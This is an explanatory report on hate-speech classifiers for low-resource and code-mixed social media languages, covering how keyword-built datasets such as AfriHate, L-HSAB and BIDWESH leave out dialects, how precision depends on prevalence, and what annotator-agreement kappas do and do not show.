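# Hate-speech classifiers for low-resource and code-mixed social media: annotation, dialect coverage and uneven over-flagging

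## What a hate-speech classifier does, and the language it has to read

A hate-speech classifier is a computer model that estimates how likely a text is to attack a person or group because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or gender. Social media companies run classifiers over new posts because users publish far more than staff could read. Annotators label thousands of posts as hateful, abusive or neutral, and training adjusts the model to match their labels as often as possible.

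Most available examples are in English. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026) conclude in their survey, *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, that models trained mainly on English often do badly in other languages, and that hate in languages with little data goes unnoticed disproportionately often. Researchers have begun to fill the gap. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), for instance, provides labelled tweets in 15 African languages, including Hausa, Nigerian Pidgin and Moroccan Arabic.

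### From post to decision

A user in Kano, in northern Nigeria, writes "Aboki, ina kwana?", which is Hausa for "Good morning, friend." The platform's classifier gives the post a score for each label, say 0.62 for hateful, 0.08 for abusive and 0.30 for neutral (these numbers are invented). The platform flags posts that score above a threshold, so if the threshold is 0.60, it flags this greeting. The word *aboki* could raise the hateful score because, although it means "friend" in northern Nigeria, it can be an insult in the south, as Muhammad and colleagues point out.

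On Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). A demoted post stays up but reaches fewer people, so its author may never know it was demoted. The greeting, at 0.62, would probably go to a human reviewer, because Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) reserved automatic removal for posts extremely likely to break its rules.

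A reviewer from Kano would clear the greeting immediately, but one from elsewhere might not. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), an 18-month study of moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, found that companies generally expect moderators to judge dialects other than their own. A Tunisian moderator might get posts from the Gulf, for example, so human review can leave a wrong flag in place.

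Companies set the threshold themselves and sometimes change it. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg's January 2025 announcement that Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". For less severe violations, Meta would wait for a user's report. Other things being equal, a higher threshold means fewer wrongful removals but more hate speech left online.

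Human reviewers are also becoming rarer. Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) already described most removals as automatic. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) set out a gradual move to "AI-first" enforcement, with newer systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online. The older systems covered about 80 languages. A covered language can still have a high error rate. People keep some decisions, such as final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reported that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026.

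### Hate speech and abusive language

Meta's current policy, *Hateful conduct*, defines hateful conduct as direct attacks on people based on race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. Abusive language, which many researchers call offensive language, is insult or profanity that does not attack anyone for such a characteristic. *AfriHate* labels a Hausa tweet that calls someone an idiot and a villager as abusive.

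Definitions of hate speech differ in which grounds they include. Muhammad and colleagues include politics, so a Yorùbá tweet disparaging everyone in the APC, a Nigerian political party, is labelled "hate" in their data. Meta's list does not include political affiliation. A classifier trained on one definition and used to enforce the other will make mistakes even if it has learned its examples perfectly.

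Swear words are a poor guide to whether a text is hateful or merely abusive. Profanity does not by itself make a text hateful, as Malmasi (2017) observed in *Detecting Hate Speech in Social Media*, and a text can denigrate a group without any profanity. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) found both problems in a classifier they trained on about 25,000 English tweets for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. It classed some quoted rap lyrics as hate speech. It also classed one tweet as neither hateful nor offensive, presumably because it contained no slur, although the tweet denied that anyone but Anglo-Saxon Protestants had a right to be alive.

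Even a post that contains a slur may not be hate speech. Meta's policy allows people to repeat slurs to condemn them, or to use them about themselves, if their intention is clear, and warns that Meta may remove the post if it isn't. How clear the intention seems depends a good deal on whether the reader knows the speaker's way of talking.

### The language of the posts

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. Kiswahili and Tamil have roughly 80 million speakers each, and Elswah and colleagues class both as low-resource. English accounts for about 64% of websites, though only 16% of the world's people speak it. More than 80% of Senegal's population speaks Wolof, yet only 32 papers were on Wolof in a survey of over 1,900 papers on African languages, which Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues (2026) cite in *Opportunities and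 Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages*. A language can also have plenty of news text online but hardly any posts with hate-speech labels. Nigerian Pidgin, another of the *AfriHate* languages, is easy to misread because much of its vocabulary looks English. For example, "I don chop" means "I have eaten."

Code-mixing, or code-switching, is the use of two or more languages within one message or sentence. "Kal meeting hai, please time par aana" ("There's a meeting tomorrow, please come on time") is Hindi with English words. The habit is common wherever people speak several languages, and Sheth, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions*, cite estimates that 43% of the world's people are bilingual and another 13% trilingual. Mixing causes trouble before a classifier starts, because software must often work out which language a post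 is in. Muhammad and colleagues report that existing language-identification tools often have low accuracy on African social media posts, and they built their own.

The Hindi sentence above is also romanised, meaning that it is written in Latin letters instead of the language's usual script, Devanagari. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) gives another example, "aap kaise hain" ("how are you?"). Many people normally type this way. The same paper cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi ones were in Latin letters. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a 2014 study of mixed Hindi-English social media in which native Hindi speakers wrote 93% of their posts in Latin letters and about 3% in Devanagari.

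Romanised spelling has no agreed standard. *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) notes that the Urdu word for "what" appears as *kia*, *kya* or *keeya*. A model that has seen only one of these spellings may not connect it with the others. Romanisation also removes the original script, the clearest sign of which language a post is in. Hindi and Urdu speakers largely understand each other but use different scripts, so the two languages are hard to tell apart when both are written in Latin letters. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) aims to reduce this difficulty.

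A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language with its own words, grammar or meanings. Moroccan, Algerian and Tunisian Arabic differ in vocabulary, and some words they share have different connotations. Within Nigeria, a greeting that uses *aboki* is friendly in Kano but could sound like a taunt in Lagos.

Register is the style of language that suits a setting, such as formal writing, banter or slang. "Hurry up, you idiot, we saved you a seat" is affectionate between friends, but calling a stranger an idiot would be an insult. Some languages have a wide gap between registers. Tamil has a formal written form and a spoken one, and people chatting online tend to use the spoken one, often in Latin letters. Researchers consulted by Elswah and colleagues said that much of the Tamil text available for training comes from formal sources such as government documents and classical literature.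 A model can therefore be trained on a lot of Tamil but little of the kind people use to joke and quarrel.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 posts picked at random from a platform, and 20 of them are hateful. The prevalence, which is the share of all posts that are hateful, is 2%. "Harmless" in the table means only that a post is not hateful, so a merely rude post counts as harmless. The numbers are invented.

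| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless posts | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, 49 out of 980, or 5%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that it flags, 16 out of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, only 16 out of 65, or about 25%.

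So a classifier that leaves 95% of harmless posts alone is still wrong about three of every four posts that it flags. The reason is that harmless posts outnumber hateful ones by 49 to 1, and a small slice of a very large group can easily exceed most of a tiny one. If *p* is the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A classifier with 94% precision on a test set where half of the posts are hateful would, with the same recall and false positive rate, have under 2% precision on a stream where one post in a thousand is. A precision figure therefore means little without the share of hateful posts in the data. In real streams that share is far below half. Even among tweets that Davidson and colleagues selected for containing terms from a hate-speech lexicon, annotators judged only 5% to be hate speech.

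Accuracy, the share of all posts that the classifier gets right, is even less informative when hate is rare. In the table it is 94.7%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98%.

With a higher threshold, the classifier wrongly flags fewer harmless posts but misses more hateful ones. If a stricter setting flags 10 of the 20 hateful posts and only 5 harmless ones, precision rises to 67% and recall falls to 50%. The right setting depends on how bad one thinks a wrongly flagged post is compared with a missed one.

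A classifier can score well overall and still identify hate speech poorly. Davidson and colleagues' best model had an overall F1 score (a single figure that combines precision and recall) of 0.90, but its precision on hate speech was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. The overall score was high because annotators had marked about three quarters of the tweets as offensive but not hateful, and the model classified those well.

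Averages can hide differences between groups of speakers in the same way. Suppose that 780 of the 980 harmless posts in the table are in a country's main dialect and 200 are in a regional one, and that 19 of the 49 wrong flags fall on the main dialect and 30 on the regional one. The false positive rate is then 2.4% for the main dialect and 15% for the regional one. Over-flagging, the flagging of harmless posts, is uneven in this case, but the overall rate of 5% does not show it.

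### Harmless posts flagged, hateful posts missed

A classifier can fail a speaker by flagging harmless things she says or by missing hate aimed at her group. The same person may experience both. One user told Elswah and colleagues that a platform had left harassing messages up despite repeated reports, then taken down the screenshots the user had posted to expose them.

Their survey of 562 frequent social media users in ten countries suggests that neither experience is unusual. About 41% had had content restricted or removed, ranging from 22% of the Kiswahili group to 58% of the Tamil group. About two thirds had reported other people's posts, and Tamil speakers were the most likely to find that platforms ignored their reports. These are users' own accounts, and some of the removed posts may well have broken the rules, so the survey cannot provide a false positive rate, but it does show where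 to look for false positives. Some Quechua speakers took advantage of the neglect by posting in Quechua what a platform would probably take down in Spanish.

Accuracy figures do not always show this distinction. Suppose a classifier is tested on 200 posts in each of two dialects, and 10 posts in each set are hateful. In the first dialect it catches all the hateful posts but also flags 10 harmless ones. In the second it flags nothing. Accuracy is 95% in both, even though speakers of the first dialect lose harmless posts and speakers of the second get no protection.

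General claims of improvement may not hold for every language. In November 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relayed a *Guardian* report in which Meta employees described AI systems that struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly take down posts. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because the systems could make fewer mistakes than reviewers on average while making more in languages such as Tamil or Hausa.

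## Collecting tweets by keyword, and the dialects that get left out

Most hate-speech datasets start with a keyword search, because hate speech is too rare to find by reading posts at random. For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 30,000 randomly chosen Nigerian tweets, of which only about 0.16% (roughly 48) were hateful. At that rate, labelling 5,000 random tweets would yield about 8 hateful ones, too few for a classifier to learn much from.

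Keyword sampling finds hateful tweets with far less labelling. The same team also collected tweets containing words from a list chosen in advance, with 89 words associated with hate and 45 that name communities often attacked in Nigeria, such as the Igbo, the Fulani and Christians. They labelled 1,607 of these tweets, and about 500, or a third, were hateful. To find 500 hateful tweets at random, they would have had to label more than 300,000, with three annotators reading each one.

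A keyword search finds only tweets that contain its keywords. Of the roughly 48 hateful tweets in the random sample, about 45 contained none of the team's keywords. That is a small number to generalise from, but the result suggests that a dataset built from those keywords alone would miss most of the hate that Nigerians post on Twitter.

### From word list to dataset

The steps below are typical, though teams change their order and skip some of them. Each step drops some posts.

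The dataset builder first writes a list of keywords, usually from hate-speech lexicons, online dictionaries and local knowledge. A search with that list misses hate that avoids the listed words. Some of it is stereotype, as in "i havent had an intelligent conversation with a woman", an example from Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*. Some of it uses code words. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 experts on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, one of whom had found people using "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear the burka. The search also misses hate in other dialects, since a list written by speakers of one variety contains that variety's insults and spellings. Several interviewees criticised companies' keyword filters for ignoring dialects.

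The keyword list also determines which harmless posts enter the dataset. A tweet from Kano about dinner contains no listed word, so the dataset will not include it. The harmless examples will mostly be posts that mention an insult or a targeted group but are not hateful.

Next, the builder sends the words to Twitter's API, the interface through which programs request tweets. In 2018–19 the free version gave researchers little access to tweets more than two weeks old, according to Shahid and colleagues, so a dataset could easily cover only what people were arguing about at the time of the search. Hateful vocabulary changes over time. A professor in Tanzania told Shahid and colleagues that people used *madoadoa* ("spots") to stir up hatred around the Kenyan election of 2007–08. By the 2022 election they had switched to *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"), a phrase from a popular song.

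A location filter keeps tweets from the right country. Tonneau and colleagues looked for users whose profile gave a location in Nigeria, then followed those users' mentions to find more until no new ones appeared. This gave them 2.8 million users and 2.2 billion tweets. The method misses users who leave the location field blank, as well as Hausa speakers in Niger or London. Filtering by country also leaves the smaller languages with only a small share of the data. English made up 77% of the tweets and Nigerian Pidgin 7%, while Hausa and Yorùbá made up about 1% each. According to *A multilingual dataset for offensive language and hate speech detection* (2024), earlier datasets for hate speech in Hausa, Yorùbá and Igbo were either entirely in English or contained less than 8% of those languages.

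To find tweets in other languages, the builder runs software that guesses each tweet's language. Shahid and colleagues' interviewees said that collection tools often mistook romanised or code-mixed posts for English because of the Latin letters. A builder who keeps only tweets labelled as Tamil will therefore miss many posts by people who type Tamil in Latin letters and mix in English words. Loosening the filter lets in other languages, because the tools confuse Tamil-English posts with Kannada-English or Telugu-English ones. Tamil researchers said they spent scarce annotation time and money checking the language by hand.

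Wolof probably has the same problem. Mbaye and colleagues note that urban Wolof has borrowed heavily from French, and that few speakers follow the official spelling, partly because whole generations went to school only in French. A strict Wolof filter would presumably favour rural speakers and people who use the official spelling over teenagers in Dakar.

Finally, the builder deletes duplicates so that one viral message does not fill the dataset. This is sensible, but it gives a slogan that thousands of people copied the same weight as a remark posted once. Many teams also strip out emoji, which can remove the laughing face that marked an insult as a joke between friends before the annotators label the text or the model trains on it.

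Some researchers also save on labelling by running the posts through an existing sentiment or toxicity tool and labelling only those it scores as negative. One Swahili researcher told Shahid and colleagues that Google's Perspective API, which scores how toxic a text is, applied American standards to Kenyan posts. Americans use "dawg" for a friend, but calling someone that in Kenya is disrespectful. Such a filter can remove the local insults the dataset was meant to collect.

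### What critics found

Researchers began to closely examine the effects of this kind of sampling around 2019. Wiegand and colleagues compared six widely cited English datasets of abusive language, none of them a purely random sample. They focused mainly on about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Many of those tweets were arguments about whether women should commentate on football, so the words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "football" and "announcer".

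Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on these tweets and ran it on 500 new ones that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them, but the researchers read them and judged at most 5% to be abusive. Its false positive rate on ordinary talk about sport was therefore at least 68%.

One account had written 99% of the dataset's racist tweets, and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could therefore do well on this data by recognising how three people write. A classifier trained on the dataset had an F1 score of 0.80 on test tweets from the same dataset. The score fell to 0.75 when the researchers deleted 25 topic words, and to between 0.53 and 0.62 when they tested the classifier on the other five datasets.

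Other datasets had skews that bear more directly on who gets flagged. In one, almost 80% of the mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts. In a set of Facebook posts, even common Arabic names such as Nahid were strongly associated with abuse. Wiegand and colleagues suggested adding random posts that contain the skewed words, limiting the number of posts per author, and testing classifiers on datasets they weren't trained on.

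Later work weakened one part of their argument. They had found that classifiers scored lower on datasets built around chosen topics than on nearly random ones, but the datasets also came from different places, including Wikipedia, Twitter and Facebook. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, drew both kinds of sample from a single source, first from Wikipedia discussion pages and then from the comment platform Civil Comments. Classifiers again scored lower on the topic-based samples, but the gap in F1, averaged over abusive and harmless posts, was only about 7 points on Wikipedia and 3 on Civil Comments, compared with about 18 between the most distant of Wiegand and colleagues' datasets. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can matter more than how it was sampled. Their finding does not weaken the football result, which came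 from one classifier's mistakes on fresh tweets.

Ousidhoum, Song and Yeung (2020), in *Comparative Evaluation of Label-Agnostic Selection Bias in Multilingual Hate Speech Datasets*, took the question beyond English. They examined eleven datasets in seven languages, including Arabic and Indonesian, and ignored the labels entirely. For each dataset they used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and then measured how similar those words were in meaning to a list of search keywords. If a topic has *n* words and the list has *m* keywords, their first score for the topic is

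(1/*nm*) × the sum of sim(*w*, *k*) over every topic word *w* and keyword *k*,

where sim is the similarity of the two words in meaning. The second score takes only the highest similarity in the topic. They then average each score over all the topics. A high score means that the dataset is largely about the search words.

All the topics Ousidhoum and colleagues examined were related to the keywords to some degree. For one English and one Arabic dataset, they also compared a general keyword list with the words used to build each dataset. The scores hardly changed, which they took as a sign that existing datasets in each language resemble one another even when different teams collected them in different ways. If so, pooling several datasets may add less variety than their combined size suggests. Because the scores describe only the data, they can indicate a risk of false positives but not how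 many occur.

Later work tried to avoid relying on a word list. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, began with a large random sample of English tweets. They trained five kinds of model on each of five older datasets, kept every tweet that any of these models scored above a threshold, and sent a random selection of those to annotators. About 14% of the labelled tweets were hateful, more than in some keyword-based datasets. For every 100 hateful tweets with a known hate word, there were about 15 without one, whereas a purely keyword-based dataset has none by construction.

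Those extra tweets were hard to detect. The best of the three models that Rahman and colleagues tested found 65 of the 119 hateful test tweets that contained a known hate word, but only 4 of the 15 that did not. Fifteen tweets are too few for a precise rate, but a lower rate is what one would expect from models that rely on listed words.

Their method needs older datasets to train the first models, and most low-resource languages have none. Rahman and colleagues therefore also tried active learning, in which a model starts from a handful of labelled posts, picks the next posts for people to label, and retrains on those labels. In a simulation on their own data, it found about 80% of the hateful tweets with half the labelling. Tonneau and colleagues used a version of this in Nigeria alongside their keywords. The model still starts from examples that someone chose, though, and if those are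 all in one dialect, it may be slow to find hate in another.

### L-HSAB: four countries, mostly one

A keyword search can favour one country as easily as one topic. *L-HSAB* (Mulki, Haddad and colleagues, 2019) was the first public set of tweets labelled for hate and abuse in Levantine Arabic, the group of dialects spoken in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and Palestine.

The tweets date from March 2018 to February 2019 and came from two sources. Some came from searches for the names of groups that people often attack, such as refugees, women, Arabs and the Druze, a religious minority. Others were tweets and replies from the timelines of politicians, activists and television presenters whose accounts were verified or had more than 100,000 followers.

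This produced 57,058 tweets. The team removed those in other dialects by hand and filtered out advertisements, duplicates, posts without text and posts not in Arabic. The language filter presumably also removed Levantine typed in Latin letters. About 6,000 tweets remained, roughly a tenth of the original set. Three annotators labelled them, and the team dropped the 154 tweets on which all three disagreed. Of the final 5,846 tweets, 3,650 (62%) were normal, 1,728 (30%) abusive and 468 (8%) hateful. Mulki and colleagues kept 129 of the hateful tweets for testing, which left 339 hateful examples for training their three-label classifiers.

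The dataset's tweets are described as Syrian and Lebanese, which leaves out Jordan and Palestine. In practice, Lebanon dominates. Haj Ahmed, Yew and colleagues (2024) found in *Navigating Dialectal Bias and Ethical Complexities in Levantine Arabic Hate Speech Detection* that the name of one Lebanese politician, Gebran Bassil, appears more than 1,000 times, or about once for every six tweets. Lebanon is mentioned around 250 times and another Lebanese politician, Wiam Wahhab, around 200 times.

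The two critiques explain the skew differently. Haj Ahmed and colleagues blame keywords about Lebanese politics. In describing the dataset, though, Mulki and colleagues mention only the names of groups and the accounts of public figures. Ousidhoum and colleagues, who had already noticed "Gebran" and "Bassil" among the dataset's topic words, attribute those words to the accounts. The accounts seem the more likely cause, since people who reply to a Lebanese politician are mostly Lebanese. These people are also arguing in public with someone famous, so the dataset probably has little teasing between friends.

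The skew matters because the countries' vocabularies differ. *Za'ran* ("thugs") is a strong insult in Lebanon and a milder one in Syria, according to Haj Ahmed and colleagues. *Shabbiha*, the name for militias that supported the Syrian government, is a loaded word in Syria but may mean much less to a Lebanese reader. Everyday words vary too. In Jordan, "now" is *halla* in the cities and *hassa* in the countryside.

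Mulki and colleagues' word counts show one possible consequence. They scored each frequent word, with a positive score meaning the word is relatively more common in hateful tweets than in normal ones. "Dogs" scored 5.85, "Syrian" 2.15 and "Arabs" 1.39. "Lebanon" scored almost exactly zero, because people also used it in plenty of normal tweets. A model trained on this data may well learn to treat "Syrian" as a sign of hate speech.

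Haj Ahmed and colleagues argue that such a model would flag harmless posts in the other Levantine dialects and miss hate in them. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They tested their own classifiers only on L-HSAB, so they report no false positive rate for, say, Jordanians. They also call L-HSAB the only public dataset of its kind, which is a little too strong, since *Let-Mi* (2021) also collects Levantine tweets, though it covers only misogyny.

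### BIDWESH: adding dialects by translation

Searching for dialect posts is slow, so in *BIDWESH*, Fayaz, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) tried translating existing comments instead. They took 3,061 comments, 1,513 hateful and 1,548 not, from BD-SHS, a hate-speech dataset of about 50,000 labelled comments in standard Bangla (Bengali). Native speakers translated each one into three regional varieties spoken in Bangladesh (Noakhali, Chittagong and Barishal), producing 9,183 sentences.

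Two people translated for each dialect. All six were between 22 and 25 years old, and most were students. They checked their translations against the originals, the research team checked them too, and the translators then labelled the sentences for their own region. "Hate" in this dataset includes plain abuse. The most common type, with 822 sentences, is "slander" alone, meaning false or defamatory remarks. The published counts by type add up to more than 1,513, so the shares are only approximate. Much of BIDWESH is therefore abusive language rather than hate speech.

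Translation supplies words and grammar that a model trained on standard Bangla may never have seen. One harmless sentence in the dataset begins "Our Sylhet", referring to a city in the north-east. "Our" is *amader* in standard Bangla, *arar* in Chittagong, *ango* in Noakhali and *mogo* in Barishal. Translation also requires no access to a platform and no software that can recognise the dialects.

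The matched sentences are also useful for testing. If a classifier passes a harmless sentence in standard Bangla but flags the same sentence in Barishal speech, the dialect's wording must be the cause, because the meaning is the same. With posts collected from each region, a difference in errors could also come from a difference in topic. Anyone who trains a model on BIDWESH has to keep all versions of a sentence in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the model could be tested on a sentence it was trained on in another dialect.

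Translation cannot supply anything that nobody first wrote in standard Bangla, such as an insult that exists only in Chittagong or a grievance between two neighbouring districts. The translators may have used some local insults to render standard ones, but that depends on what six young people thought of. The 9,183 sentences also contain only 3,061 different messages, and any bias in how the original comments were collected carries over into all three dialects.

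The harmless half has the same limitation, which is probably more serious for over-flagging. The harmless sentences in BIDWESH are things people said in standard Bangla, put into dialect, so they don't show how people in Noakhali talk when they gossip or tease each other. A word that is rude in standard Bangla but friendly in one district would probably not appear in its friendly sense. During checking, the team also removed fragments of English and emoji, and looked for sentences that mixed dialects or slipped into standard Bangla. All of these are found in online posts, so the cleaned sentences are tidier than the posts a classifier would have to classify.

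Fayaz and colleagues do not report any classifier results, so it is still unclear how much the translated data improves detection in the three dialects. Hand translation is better than some alternatives, though. Shahid and colleagues' interviewees criticised companies for filling gaps with machine translation. Kenyan researchers said that Google Translate favoured outdated forms of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English, and Tanzanian researchers found that it favoured Kenyan Sheng over standard Tanzanian Swahili. Interviewees also said that companies relied on old Bible translations and colonial-era texts for Quechua.

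### After free access ended

Reusing old datasets has become more attractive because new posts are harder to collect. Twitter, now called X, ended the free access on which many academic collections depended. According to Shahid and colleagues, X, Meta and Reddit have restricted their APIs and blocked programs that scrape posts from web pages. Meta also closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let researchers follow public posts on its platforms. TikTok offers researchers an API only in the United States and Europe, which excludes most researchers based in Africa or South Asia who study hate speech in local languages. An interviewee at TikTok said that competition since the release of ChatGPT has made companies want to keep their data for their own language models.

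Some of the researchers Shahid and colleagues interviewed had stopped studying online harms in their regions. Others copied posts by hand, ran surveys, reused data from research competitions or asked people to donate WhatsApp messages. These methods were slow, and the datasets were inconsistent and often too small to train a model. People who worked inside the companies said they could get such data easily. The 22 interviews show how the restrictions affected particular researchers, but not how many datasets were never created.

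Collections made before the change have become more valuable and harder to replace. Tonneau and colleagues' Nigerian tweets run up to July 2023. L-HSAB stops in February 2019, before the Lebanese protests later that year. Even some older datasets are no longer easy to reconstruct. Ousidhoum and colleagues had to download the tweets in one large English dataset again through Twitter's API, and they got only those that had not been deleted.

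Code-mixed text may be the biggest loss, because it is rare in the news articles and official documents that remain easy to collect. A Tamil researcher told Shahid and colleagues that tools built on pure Tamil work badly on the mix of Tamil and English that people post, and that his team can no longer get new examples of it from social media.

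## Labels from native speakers and what their agreement shows

A hate-speech classifier learns to copy the decisions of the people who labeled its training posts. If those annotators mistake a friendly word for an insult, the classifier will probably do the same. Researchers working on low-resource languages usually guard against this by recruiting native speakers and reporting how often they agreed. But native speakers can still disagree with one another, or agree on a reading that people in the next region would reject.

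AfriHate, a collection of labelled tweets in 15 African languages, is a good case to study closely because Muhammad and colleagues released the individual annotators' labels as well as the final ones.

### How AfriHate got its labels

The tweets date from 2012 to 2023. To find them, the team asked native speakers for hateful, abusive or controversial words, then asked social media influencers to invite their followers to suggest more through an anonymous form. They also took words from existing hate-speech lexicons. The Kinyarwanda list had 626 words and the Swahili list had 36. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers also picked tweets by hand, partly from the accounts of public figures who often post abuse.

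In a trial round, annotators labelled a random batch of these tweets. Most of the Hausa tweets were neutral, even though the team had used keywords to find them. The team therefore added a step for eight languages, including Hausa, Twi, Nigerian Pidgin and Moroccan Arabic. In this step, which they call pre-annotation, each annotator picked out the tweets likely to be hateful or abusive from a separate pool. Several annotators then labelled those tweets.

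Crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk have hardly any workers who speak these languages, so the team trained native speakers and put one in charge of quality for each language. Annotators followed written guidelines and labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral. For hateful tweets, they also marked the grounds of the attack, such as ethnicity or religion. They set aside tweets in the wrong language, which may have removed some heavily code-mixed ones.

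Three or four people labelled each tweet, and the majority decided the label. Seven of the 15 languages, including Hausa, Twi and Nigerian Pidgin, had only three annotators in total, so the same three people labelled every tweet in those languages.

Two details of the voting could tilt the labels towards over-flagging. First, in the languages with pre-annotation, the first judgement counted as a fourth vote. Since there were only three annotators in all, the person who made that judgement presumably labelled the same tweet again later and so had two of the four votes. Second, according to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), four people labelled each tweet in Amharic, Oromo, Somali, Tigrinya and Yorùbá, and when they split two against two, "hate" took priority over the other labels. If two annotators thought a Somali tweet was hateful and two thought it was harmless, the classifier was trained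 to treat it as hateful.

A platform that worries more about missed hate than about wrong flags might choose the same rule. The choice matters most where annotators disagree most. Somali and Tigrinya have the lowest agreement in AfriHate, so they probably had many ties.

### *Aboki*, and where a native speaker comes from

The Hausa keywords brought in many neutral tweets, which Muhammad and colleagues explain with the example of *aboki*, a word that means "friend" in the north but can be an insult in southern Nigeria.

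The same word is hard to label. Suppose someone tweets "Thank you, aboki" in Nigerian Pidgin, which people speak in both regions. An annotator who grew up in Kano would call the tweet neutral. One who grew up in Lagos, and has mostly heard the word as a jibe, might call it abusive. Both are native speakers, and each is right about the language as she knows it. They would need to know where the author comes from, which they can't learn from the tweet.

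A majority vote hides disagreement among speakers without resolving it. If 40% of a language's speakers hear some word as an insult, and a team recruits three annotators at random, there is about a 35% chance that at least two of them hear it that way. Since the same three people label every tweet, that one draw decides nearly every label that depends on the word. If the majority of the three hear an insult, the classifier is trained on consistent labels and cannot learn from them that most speakers would disagree.

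If all three annotators come from Kano, they will all label every friendly use of *aboki* as not abusive, and their agreement score will be excellent. Three annotators from Lagos would also have an excellent score if they all labelled the same tweets as abusive.

### What a kappa measures

Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which compares how often annotators agreed with how often they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

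The calculation starts with observed agreement, which is the share of pairs of annotators who gave a tweet the same label, averaged over all the tweets. If three people label a tweet hateful, hateful and neutral, one of the three possible pairs agrees. AfriHate uses the free-marginal kappa, which assumes that someone labelling by chance would use every label equally often. With *k* labels, two such people would agree 1/*k* of the time, so

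kappa = (observed agreement − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

AfriHate's kappas range from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and isiZulu. The dataset has three labels, so chance agreement is one third. These kappas therefore mean that two trained native speakers following the same guidelines agreed on about 64% of tweets in Somali and Tigrinya, and about 87% in Kinyarwanda and isiZulu.

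The weak point of free-marginal kappa is its assumption that annotators choosing at random would use each label equally often. Suppose that 90% of annotators' labels are neutral, 5% abusive and 5% hateful, and that pairs agree 85% of the time. The free-marginal kappa is (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67, or 0.78, which looks very good. But two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 81.5% of the time (0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05²), mostly because both chose "neutral". Fleiss's kappa, another common measure, uses 81.5% as chance agreement and comes to only 0.19. The free-marginal kappa does not show that these annotators barely agree about which tweets are hateful or abusive.

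AfriHate reports a kappa of 0.75 for both Hausa and Twi, which means pairs of annotators agreed about 83% of the time in each language. In Hausa, 60% of the final labels are neutral and 35% abusive, while in Twi 84% are abusive. If annotators used each label about as often as it appears in the final data, Fleiss's kappa would be about 0.68 for Hausa and only about 0.40 for Twi. The Twi annotators agreed mainly because most of the posts they labelled were abusive.

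Comparisons between datasets have to allow for differences in how agreement is measured. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of gender-based online abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili, reports moderate agreement and compares it with AfriHate's range of 0.46 to 0.81. But ALTO uses Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Fleiss's kappa and unlike AfriHate's measure, accounts for how common each label is. AfriHate's scores would probably be lower on the same measure.

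### Easier tweets, higher agreement

Agreement also depends on which tweets people are asked to label. Muhammad and colleagues think their own selection raised agreement. They attribute the high agreement in Hausa and isiZulu to pre-annotation, and in Kinyarwanda and Twi to hand-picking tweets that already looked abusive.

Agreement was generally higher in the languages with pre-annotation. Those eight languages have an average kappa of 0.73, and the other seven average 0.58. However, isiXhosa (0.62) and Moroccan Arabic (0.61) had pre-annotation and did no better than Amharic (0.63), which had none. The languages also had different annotators and keywords, so the gap can't all be attributed to selection.

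Selecting tweets that look abusive before annotation would raise agreement because it leaves annotators fewer borderline cases to argue about. But the borderline tweets left out include banter between friends and insults that a group uses about itself, which are the harmless posts a classifier is most likely to flag.

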